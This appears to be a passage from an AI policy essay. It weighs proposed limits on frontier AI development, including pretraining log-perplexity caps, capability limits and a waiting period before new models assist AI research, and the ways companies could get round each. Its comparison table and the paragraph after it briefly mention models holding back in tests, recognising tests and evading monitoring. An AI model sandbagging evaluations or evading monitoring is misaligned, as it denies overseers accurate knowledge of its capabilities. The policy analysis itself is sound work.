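Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models came from better pretraining. It predicts the Epoch scores of 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from each model's release date and the log-perplexity of its pretrained base model, adjusting for differences between tokenizers. At the same log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight reasoning models. So about 52% of the progress came from something other than better pretraining, with a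 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

If closed models are similar, a cap could cut the pace of progress by half at most. The reduction might be smaller, because the companies in the study could improve pretraining and would work harder on other methods if they couldn't. But those methods might reach diminishing returns sooner without better pretrained models to build on. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over well to closed developers. Still, halving the pace would be a large effect for a single rule. The estimate also barely changed when the study measured log-perplexity on web text instead of on code.

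Larsen and colleagues worry that developers could get around the cap in the longer term. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training, and that these could then build even smarter systems without exceeding the cap.

They also warn that unused progress would build up, because companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the cap stopped them from applying to their largest models. Someone outside the agreement could steal the discoveries, and if the cap ended or a company broke it, capabilities could jump back towards the old trend. If gw's explanation of OpenAI's stall is right, the company's rapid gains in 2026 were an accidental example of such a jump.

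Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. Gaining time now is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the delay, and a flawed standard can be improved. Starting with a flawed limit seems reasonable, since even Ivanov's upper estimate implies that a cap could remove a quarter of the progress. But that depends on companies treating the first version as a starting point. Those that had just moved their money into reinforcement learning would have a strong reason to oppose extending the limit to it.

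### Limits that cover several methods

Pachocki and his critics disagree less than the headlines suggested, because he asked for "other measurements" alongside log-perplexity. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues would also limit research into pretraining methods.

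Amodei's second essay on pacing, from 30 November 2026, instead proposes five principles for legislation, including outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). InfoQ explains that under the speed limit, a company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.

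These limits differ in how easily a company could escape them by changing method.

| Limit on | Ways round it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Better data and methods, more inference compute | Efficient models can be as capable as large ones |
| Log-perplexity | Reasoning training, more inference compute | Companies can make the score look worse than it is |
| Log-perplexity and pretraining research | The same, but with less unused progress | Inspectors have to follow research inside each company |
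| Capability after all training | Holding back in tests | The company has already built the model |
| Use of new models in AI research | Relying on older models | Inspectors have to see how each company uses its models |

The last two limits in the table, the capability limit and the waiting period, are weakened least by redirection because they apply however a company trained its model. They are also the hardest to check from outside. Checking a capability limit requires tests that models cannot recognise as tests, and Pachocki expects such testing to become more difficult. Checking a waiting period requires someone inside the company to watch what the new model does.

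The waiting period's effect on speed is also modest. If a new generation takes four months to train and training couldn't begin until the wait was over, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and 60 to 90 days by 50–75%. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers and older models could keep working. The wait is mainly meant to stop a new model from being used to improve its successor before anyone has studied it.

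The industry has not yet agreed on any combination of these limits. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that companies had discussed, and predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be difficult. In a slowdown, a company would at least give up less capability by agreeing to a 90-day wait.
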